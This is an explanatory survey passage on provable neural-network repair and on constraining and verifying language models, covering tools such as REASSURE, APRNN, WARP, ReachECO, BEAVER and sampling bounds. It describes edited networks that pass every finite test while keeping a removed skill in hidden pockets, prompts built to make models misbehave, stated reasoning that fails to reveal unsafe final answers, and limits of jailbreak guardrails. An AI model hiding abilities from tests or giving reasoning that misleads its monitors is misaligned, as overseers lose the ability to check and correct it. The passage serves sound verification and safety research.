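Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output must stay between 0 and 2. Only the region where both units are on violates this. There f = 3·x1 + x2 − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). REASSURE repairs it in three steps:

1. A linear program finds a linear correction p that makes every output in the region acceptable while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. Here p = −(x1 + x2)/2, which lowers the output at (1, 1) to 2.
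2. A support network g outputs 1 throughout the region and falls to 0 just outside it. It uses two ReLUs for each of the region's boundaries and one more to check that the input is on the right side of all of them.
3. The repaired network is f + relu(p + g − 1) − relu(−p + g − 1).

Inside the region, g is 1 and the added terms equal p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero because p lies between −1 and 0. In the narrow strip between these two areas, the correction shrinks gradually to zero, so the network stays continuous.

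REASSURE can find a patch for any faulty input, and the patch also corrects every other fault in the same region. Regions that do not border the patched one keep their outputs, and a bordering region that met the specification still meets it. But acceptable outputs inside the patched region can change. For example, f is 2 at (1, 0), which was allowed, and the patch lowers it to 1.5. This method would be of little use for N, because three of its four regions contain outputs above 1.8.

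Patches also make the network larger. A region in a network with 300 units can have about 300 boundaries, so its support network may add 600 ReLUs, and each faulty region needs its own patch. In a large image classifier, two photographs rarely share a linear region, so a patch may correct little beyond the photograph it was made for.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several methods, including its own tool, PatchPro. REASSURE and Sotoudeh and Thakur's method repaired every case for both local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties. On local robustness, REASSURE and PatchPro consistently had the least drawdown. These results are good evidence for REASSURE because the developers of a competing tool reported them. On ACAS Xu, PatchPro had no drawdown and did better than REASSURE.

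### Keeping the architecture

A repair that adds a second copy of the weights or a set of patches may not fit the software or chip that runs the original network. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by changing only the values of the existing weights. The user gives the corners of a convex region of inputs, and the repaired network satisfies the specification at every point in that region.

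Changing ordinary weights moves the linear regions, so a new crease could appear inside the shape, and checking the corners would then not be enough. A solver can prevent this with additional constraints that keep each unit either on at every corner or off at every corner. A first-layer unit that meets this constraint stays in the same state throughout the shape, because its input is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. Once every first-layer unit has a fixed state, the same argument applies to each later layer in turn. The network is then linear on the whole shape, so checking the corners is enough.

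Their tool, APRNN, ran faster, handled larger networks and generalised better than the two earlier methods in their own tests on MNIST, ImageNet and ACAS Xu networks. But in the PatchPro comparison, it failed on some small networks. A provable method guarantees any repair it returns, but it may not find one. Describing a shape by its corners also limits how many inputs can vary, because the number of corners of a box doubles with each input, from 32 for the five ACAS Xu inputs to over a million for 20 inputs.

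### A verifier in the loop

These methods need someone to supply the faulty inputs or regions, but a verifier can find them instead. In a loop like the one that searches for safety certificates, the verifier returns a counterexample, the developer retrains the network on it, and the verifier checks the result. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) gives results for ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2. Four of these networks were each repaired using three ways of searching for counterexamples, and 11 of the 12 attempts succeeded. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on 99.1% to 99.8% of a large grid of inputs.

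The loop ends only when the verifier proves the property, so a successful repair covers the property's whole five-dimensional range. However, the loop is not guaranteed to end, because retraining on one counterexample can create another.

### WARP: text classifiers

Transformers are much larger than these networks, and provable repair has mostly changed only their last layer. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) does this, after some fine-tuning, to guarantee the right label for a chosen set of images. In a yes-or-no text classifier, the last layer has only two rows of weights, which may not be enough to correct a long list of errors. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the second-to-last layer, which has many more weights.

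An activation function follows this layer, so the scores are not linear in its weights. WARP replaces the function with its tangent, solves for new weights, and repeats the process from those weights. For example, suppose a score is tanh(w), w starts at 0, and the score has to reach 0.5. Using the tangent at 0 gives w = 0.5, where the true score is 0.462. Using the tangent at that point gives w = 0.548, where the true score is 0.499, and another step closes most of the remaining gap.

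Each step solves a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares (here, the size of the weight change) under linear constraints. The constraints require the correct label to lead by a set margin on every text in the repair list, and every text in a second list, the remain set, to keep its current label. Because tangents only approximate the network, Hsu and colleagues also check the finished network on both lists.

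On two text classifiers, WARP satisfied both lists completely. On new attacks, it did up to 18.8 percentage points better than methods based on gradient descent. However, when the weights have too little influence on the scores, WARP first fine-tunes the classifier briefly. Hsu and colleagues drew up both lists after this step, so the figure for the remain set does not count any labels that the fine-tuning spoiled as drawdown.

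WARP also computes a radius for each repaired text from the margin and a Lipschitz constant, as in the rounding-aware check. The text's label cannot change while the inputs to the repaired layer stay within that radius. Replacing one word may move those inputs much further than the radius, so WARP does not guarantee that the label will stay the same when the text is rephrased.

### ReachECO: controllers in their loop

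A controller's mistake may come several steps before the accident. The cart, for example, started braking at position 0.9, but it needed to start by 0.85 to stay within its limit of 1.

Kresse and colleagues designed ReachECO to trace such failures back. Their controllers divide the states into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take one action throughout each cell. ReachECO follows the set of reachable states forward until some action leads to a violation, then searches for a safe alternative. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches again, this time for a safe continuation one step longer. For the cart, no action avoids the violation at 0.99, 0.95 or 0.9, so ReachECO goes back to 0.85 and changes the action there to braking. Fixing two failures can require different actions in the same cell, so the final choice of actions has to resolve all the failures together.

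Their controllers compile exactly into circuits of small lookup tables, so a patch can change the action in one cell without affecting any other. A ReLU controller has no such cells, and changing its weights to fix one state can affect many others.

A successful repair guarantees that every run from the stated starting states avoids the unsafe ones, including between the controller's decisions. The guarantee lasts for a fixed number of steps, or forever if the reachable set stops growing, and it assumes the equations of motion are correct. ReachECO always stops, but it may return "unknown" because its reachable sets can contain states that the real system never reaches. Kresse and colleagues report successful repairs on three simulated tasks: cruise control, docking and driving.

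### Removing one skill and keeping another

Some edits aim to remove one ability without damaging others. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) checks such edits with a solver. Suppose N's units feed two separate outputs, A = relu(x1 + x2) − 0.5 and B = relu(x1 − x2) − 0.5, and a positive value means the network shows that ability. Setting the first unit to zero makes A equal −0.5 everywhere and leaves B unchanged. A removal certificate proves that A is never positive in a stated region, and a preservation certificate proves that B still gives the right answers in its own regions.

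Steering is a milder edit that adds a constant to a unit's input. Subtracting 1 from the first unit's input gives A = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5, which is still positive on about 3% of the square, near the corner (1, 1).

Tests can miss such a pocket. Uddin and colleagues prove that for any finite set of test inputs, some edited network passes every test but keeps the skill elsewhere. This holds even if a fixed rule chooses each test from the earlier answers. Their construction hides a narrow bump, made of three ReLUs, between the tested points. In one example, the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide, which a grid of 40,401 points and 300 random inputs missed. An SMT solver found it by analyzing the weights. Such pockets can also arise by accident. A search of 160 ordinarily trained networks with four or five inputs found three, each covering less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

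The exact solver works only on small piecewise-linear networks. For a small standard transformer, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which handled about nine times as many varying inputs. These inputs are embeddings, so the regions may contain points that don't correspond to any text. The certificates also require a formula for the skill, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful abilities may not have one.

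### Some weights, all inputs

Deciding whether a network can be repaired means deciding whether some weights exist for which a property holds on all inputs. This is a harder kind of problem than verification, which checks the property for fixed weights. Wurm considers repairs that change at most a given number of weights. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that also contains the search for a backdoor trigger and is probably harder than NP. If they can be any real numbers, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, one level above the polynomial root problem. Wurm conjectures, but has not proved, that repair is among the hardest problems in both classes.

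Solving the problem with real numbers and then rounding can undo the repair. If N's weights had to be multiples of 1/4, rounding 0.9 to the nearest multiple would give 1, which would bring back the original fault. The best permitted value would be 0.75. Wurm therefore suggests that developers of repair tools state which of the two problems their tools solve.

The provable methods avoid the general problem by restricting what can change, which inputs they cover, or both.

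| Method | What it changes | Where its guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-copy repair | one layer of the second copy | listed inputs, or shapes whose linear regions it can list |
| REASSURE | adds patches | the linear regions of known faults |
| APRNN | existing weights | listed inputs, or shapes with listed corners |
| Verifier in the loop | existing weights | the whole specification, if the loop ends |
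| WARP | the layer before the last | the repair list and the remain set |
| ReachECO | actions in some policy cells | all modelled runs from the starting states |
| Certified edits | nothing, they check a finished edit | the stated regions for each skill |

### Fine-tuning and heuristic search

Many repair methods give no guarantee and search for weights that do better in tests. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate how much each unit contributes to a fault, then try changes to the units with the highest estimates and keep the changes that work best. They report better results than earlier methods at removing backdoors, resisting attacks and reducing unfairness, with a typical accuracy loss below 2%. To locate a backdoor, however, the method compares the faulty network with a clean one, and a developer who has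 a clean network could usually deploy that instead. Tests were also the only support for the edits that language models made to the radiotherapy networks.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model-fixing methods under the same conditions. Retraining or fine-tuning the whole model improved accuracy most and corrected the most errors. Methods that adjust a layer improved accuracy more than methods that adjust single units, but corrected fewer errors. Every kind of method worked less well on larger models. No method achieved the best repairs and improved accuracy while preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct predictions.

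The study provides little evidence about linear-programming repair because it includes neither Sotoudeh and Thakur's method nor APRNN. It tested only two layer methods, REASSURE and one that You and colleagues ran in a reduced form because its verification step was so slow. They measured success by accuracy on future inputs, whereas REASSURE is guaranteed only to correct the regions around known faults. For a developer who wants a classifier to make fewer mistakes overall, fine-tuning is probably the better choice. If a particular failure must never happen again, a verifier needs to check the fine-tuned classifier.

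## Constraining and checking language models

Language models are far larger than the networks that exact verifiers can handle. But they generate text one token at a time, and a developer can intervene before each token. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A separate program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

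### Grammar-constrained generation

Suppose a program needs the model's answer to be either {"alarm": true} or {"alarm": false}. Grammar-constrained generation adds an automaton, a simple machine that changes from one state to another as it reads characters. Its current state determines which characters may come next. At each step:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
2. The automaton marks every token that can still lead to a valid text.
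3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

If the text so far is {"alarm": and the model gives "true" a probability of 0.3, "false" 0.1 and invalid tokens 0.6, excluding the invalid tokens and rescaling gives "true" 0.75 and "false" 0.25. Tokens don't always match the units of the grammar (one token may contain both "true" and the closing bracket), so the program has to test every character in a token. It can do this in advance for each state of the automaton. An automaton with finitely many states cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth, so programming languages need a parser, which stores the open brackets in memory that can grow.

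Like a runtime shield, this method works for any weights and any prompt. Its guarantee fails only if generation reaches a length limit before the text is complete.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output. At (1, 0), N outputs 2 and the alarm should sound, but {"alarm": false} is still a valid answer. A C grammar accepts programs with security holes, and a free-text field can contain a threat. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also points out that filters and constraints do not protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who runs it can remove them.

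Constrained generation can also change which valid answer is most likely. Suppose the grammar allows only "left now" and "right now". Without the constraint, the model starts with "left" 90% of the time, but then continues with "now" only 1% of the time. It starts with "right" 10% of the time and then continues with "now" 90% of the time. The two valid texts have probabilities of 0.009 and 0.09, so 91% of the valid texts it produces are "right now". With the constraint, the model still starts with "left" 90% of the time, because "left" can lead to a valid text, and "now" is then the only option. It therefore produces "left now" 90% of the time.

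Discarding invalid texts and trying again would give the right proportions but take about ten attempts per answer here, and far more for a strict grammar. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses earlier attempts to adjust the probabilities. After finding that only 1% of the probability after "left" leads to valid texts, it multiplies the probability of "left" by 0.01 in later attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) starts from a valid text and repeatedly proposes another valid text, accepting or rejecting each change so that the proportions converge to the right ones.

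A strict grammar can also make answers worse by preventing the model from writing out intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to marked parts of the text, such as the final formula. This improved accuracy on symbolic reasoning problems by up to ten percentage points.

### Type and solver checks

Some rules of a programming language go beyond its grammar. If a variable must hold a number, the code after the equals sign must produce a number. But a checker cannot block a text variable called "name" there, because it may continue as "name.length", which is a number. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for a continuation that would give the right type and blocks a token only if there is none. In TypeScript, this cut compilation errors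 by more than half. The method guarantees more than a grammar constraint does, but still only the form of the code, since code that compiles can do the wrong thing.

A solver can enforce arithmetic rules in the same way. Suppose the model writes the power settings for two motors that share 2 kilowatts, and neither setting may be negative. Once the model has written 1.5 for the first motor, the solver can deduce that the second setting must be at most 0.5, and the program blocks any token that would make it larger. The program must also block 2.5 as the first setting, since no second setting could then satisfy the rule.

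The main drawback is that the solver may have to check thousands of tokens at each step. If it runs out of time on one of them, the program has to block that token to preserve the guarantee, even though the token might have led to a valid text.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A verifier could prove something about the model itself by letting the input vary and bounding the output, as it does for image classifiers. Attention makes this harder for transformers. For each position in the text, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for every position it can look back to, a key and a value. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

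In a ReLU network, the solver multiplies unknowns only by fixed weights, but an attention score is a product of unknowns because the query and the key both depend on the input. If both equal x, where x is between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −1. Splitting into cases by which units are on or off doesn't help, because a product of unknowns is curved everywhere. The softmax is curved too, and each attention weight it produces depends on every score. The head then multiplies these attention weights by values that also depend on the input.

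The 2026 verification contest shows how small a transformer has to be for current tools. Ladner and colleagues describe two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads per layer. The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They divide each image into only 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. The properties let each colour value change by only 1/255, but the contest's winner still left more than a third of them unproved.

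### Vertex-Softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem exactly. Given a range for each score, it finds the smallest possible weighted average.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with the values 0, 1 and 2, and the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 2. Each weight is then between 0.2 and 0.5. Bounding the weights separately shows that the average is at least 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But these weights add up to 0.9, which is impossible. In the true minimum, every exponential is at one end of its range, with the tokens of lowest value at the upper end and the rest at the lower end. Only the switching point is unknown, so there are four candidates:

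| Tokens at the upper end | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 |
| the first | (0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 |
| the first two | (0 + 2 + 2)/5 = 0.8 |
| all three | (0 + 2 + 4)/6 = 1 |

The minimum is 0.75. With 49 tokens, there are 50 candidates instead of 2^49 combinations.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small attention networks that classify MNIST digits. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method proved robust.

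| Task | Radius | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| all ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| all ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large when the network only has to distinguish 0 from 1, but most images in the ten-digit task remain unproved. The method treats the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same image. No method that uses only the range of each score can do better. The rest of the looseness must have another source.

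### Conic bounds

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the difficulty of finding an attention head's exact worst case to the product of query and key. A computer can find the worst case efficiently if the query is fixed and only the keys and values vary. If the query varies too, and each number in the tokens has its own range, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. The softmax, which people often blame, is therefore not what makes the problem hard.

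Ataei's method replaces each product of unknowns with a new unknown and adds constraints that relate the new unknowns to each other. This gives a convex problem, which solvers handle well. Halving the size of the permitted change cuts the bound's error to about a quarter, while the head's output moves about half as much, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that movement as the changes get smaller. Interval bounds don't improve in this way because their error only halves.

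The conic bound was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN loses accuracy because it bounds one operation at a time. A loose bound leaves the user unsure whether the network is fragile or the method is weak, and knowing how far off the bound can be helps to settle this.

However, these bounds apply to single heads, not to GPT-2's final output. They also cover small changes to the numbers that represent tokens, while rephrasing a question replaces whole tokens. Ataei shows that a computer can also find the exact worst case over a list of possible token replacements. This is closer to how text varies, but the result again covers only one head. The safeNLP benchmark avoids attention by verifying only the small classifier that reads the embeddings.

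### Exploring the possible answers

A verifier can avoid bounding attention by fixing the prompt. This also fixes the model's probabilities, so the only uncertainty is which tokens the program will draw. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

BEAVER, a tool developed by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores this tree and tracks the total probability of the completed safe answers it has found, the completed unsafe ones, and everything unexplored. Suppose these totals are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The probability of a safe answer is then at least 0.6, which would be the case if all the unexplored answers were unsafe, and at most 0.9, if they were all safe.

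BEAVER then runs the model on the most probable unfinished answer. Suppose this answer has probability 0.2, and the model ends it safely half the time, ends it unsafely a quarter of the time, and otherwise continues. The totals become 0.7 safe, 0.15 unsafe and 0.15 unexplored, so the bounds tighten to 0.7 and 0.85. If the user requires a safe answer at least 90% of the time, BEAVER can now certify that the prompt is risky, which it couldn't do when the upper bound was exactly 0.9.

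The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that expanding the most probable unfinished answer first is the best strategy for resolving everything above a given probability, such as 0.001. An answer never becomes more probable as it gets longer, so any method has to expand every unfinished answer above 0.001, and BEAVER expands only those.

A separate program, the oracle, decides whether an answer is safe. For this, Wadhwa and colleagues used a list of 3,294 leaked email addresses, a set of rules for detecting insecure code, and a classifier for toxic language. The guarantee depends on the oracle, so if the classifier misses an insult, BEAVER counts that answer as safe.

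The evaluation covered five models with public weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Many prompts included instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the results don't describe ordinary use. A prompt is risky if the model gives an acceptable answer less than 90% of the time. The baseline for comparison was a verifier that draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the different ones.

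| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Undecided by sampling | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Undecided by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 |

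BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt and left fewer prompts undecided than the sampling verifier in every case. On toxicity, it certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with less than a quarter of the model runs. Sampling wastes effort because it often draws the same answer again, which adds nothing to the totals. BEAVER's bounds can still be wide. For Qwen2.5-14B on toxicity, the average lower bound was 0.4% and the average upper bound was 39.4%. These bounds were enough to certify 262 prompts as risky, but they are too far apart to show how often the model gives an acceptable answer.

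The method can also check whether a model's stated reasoning predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning from two models and applied BEAVER to the answers that could follow each chain. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky for 22% of one model's chains and 49% of the other's, so reading the reasoning would have missed these violations.

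Answer length matters more for BEAVER than model size. The tests stopped at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, so a "safe" prompt may still lead to something harmful later in the text. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 32-token text has a probability of 0.034, but after 66 tokens the probability is below 0.001, and BEAVER would leave every longer answer unexplored. The search can stop early on an unfinished answer only if it already contains a violation that no later token can undo, because an answer that is safe so far may become harmful with the next token.

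BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. Its results apply only when the program draws tokens from those probabilities without changing them.

### Bounds from sampling

For long answers or a model behind a company's interface, the alternative is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method. If none of 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt is harmful, the probability of a harmful answer is between 0 and 0.53%, with 99% confidence. This interval doesn't depend on how many tokens each answer has.

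At this confidence level, the sampling method may give a wrong interval up to 1% of the time, or about three times in 300. BEAVER's bounds have no such exceptions. The sampling method's lower limit also stays at zero until a harmful answer is drawn, which takes about a million draws on average if the probability is one in a million. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' examples, sampling found no harmful answers at one setting of the model's randomness and four at a higher setting, each of which made the interval jump.

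They therefore propose searching for harmful answers. Their method compares the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless replies, and uses the difference to steer the search towards harmful tokens. It then adds up the probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful texts it finds. The steering doesn't have to be reliable, because poor steering only makes the search find fewer harmful texts. In the example with totals of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the method would report that the probability of harm is at least 0.1.

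This method can show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of it and found that it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did with the same budget. A third-party comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Translation into weighted automata

Both tree searches work poorly on long answers because they follow each text separately. A weighted automaton can cover infinitely many texts at once. It has finitely many states, and each token moves it from one state to another with a weight, such as a probability. For example, an automaton with a single state might write a harmless word with probability 0.5, write a forbidden word with probability 0.1, and stop with probability 0.4. If p is the probability that a forbidden word ever appears, then p = 0.1 + 0.5·p, because the automaton returns to the same state after a harmless word.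 This gives p = 0.2, which covers texts of all lengths.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step translation of a one-layer transformer. The first step rewrites attention as a recurrent network whose hidden state holds a running total of the exponentials and a running average of the values. This is exact for a given query, but each new token has its own query, so the network has to reread the text for each one.

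The second step, an approximation, builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and fills each cell with the network's output for that combination. If a small automaton can reproduce the outputs, the table has a simple structure (low rank), and standard linear algebra recovers the automaton from it. But the table grows very quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, it would have about 6 × 10^18 entries.

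Agarwal and colleagues also give a test that uses only samples to judge whether a model's output distribution is close to an automaton's. A user could then verify the automaton and apply the result to the model, allowing for the difference between them. This difference matters most for rare harmful texts. If the two distributions may differ by 1%, the model could still write a forbidden word in about 1% of its answers, even if the automaton is proven never to write one.

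### The NIST proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". If the proof showed that no property of a language model could hold for every prompt, it would rule out much of what verifiers try to do.

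Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks certain prompts. He assumes at first that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. Infinitely many prompts are then unacceptable, because adding harmless text to a bad prompt gives another bad one. He also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

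1. For some large number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
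4. This program can be much shorter than n bits, because it only has to contain the number n and a fixed set of instructions. If it ever output a prompt, the statement about that prompt would be false, although the checker had accepted a proof of it.

So the program never finds a proof, and some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof. But these statements concern the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. It therefore does not follow that some harmful prompt always gets through. The same argument applies to a system that refuses every prompt, which nobody can jailbreak.

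Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. For these models, short programs might be able to output every blocked prompt. He counts this case as support for the theorem because the checker cannot prove the statement, but the statement is then false, and no reliable checker should accept it.

NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. Vassilev also cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. That result is better evidence that current guardrails are weak than the proof is.

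### What a checker can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each program submitted by an AI assistant may run. One rule is that the program must never perform a certain forbidden action. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but the paper proves that no checking procedure can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

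For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A general method for approving all safe programs would have to settle every question of this kind.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so a proof about one program may still be possible. It also assumes that programs may run forever, whereas N always finishes after a few additions and a language model limited to 32 tokens always stops. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but that any checker that is always right must run for nearly the full limit on some programs. The obstacle for systems with limits is therefore the amount of computation, which also stops BEAVER on long answers.

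A gatekeeper can also refuse every program that comes without a proof. It will then reject some safe programs, but it never has to approve an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless somebody constructs them on purpose. A developer who wants approval can write programs that are easy to check.

Grammar-constrained generation restricts a model's output to strings that a formal grammar allows. A model that can answer only {"alarm": true} or {"alarm": false} will never write instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt. This can be proved by checking only the automaton that encodes the grammar and the few lines of code that apply it. An adversarial prompt can still make the model give the wrong answer.
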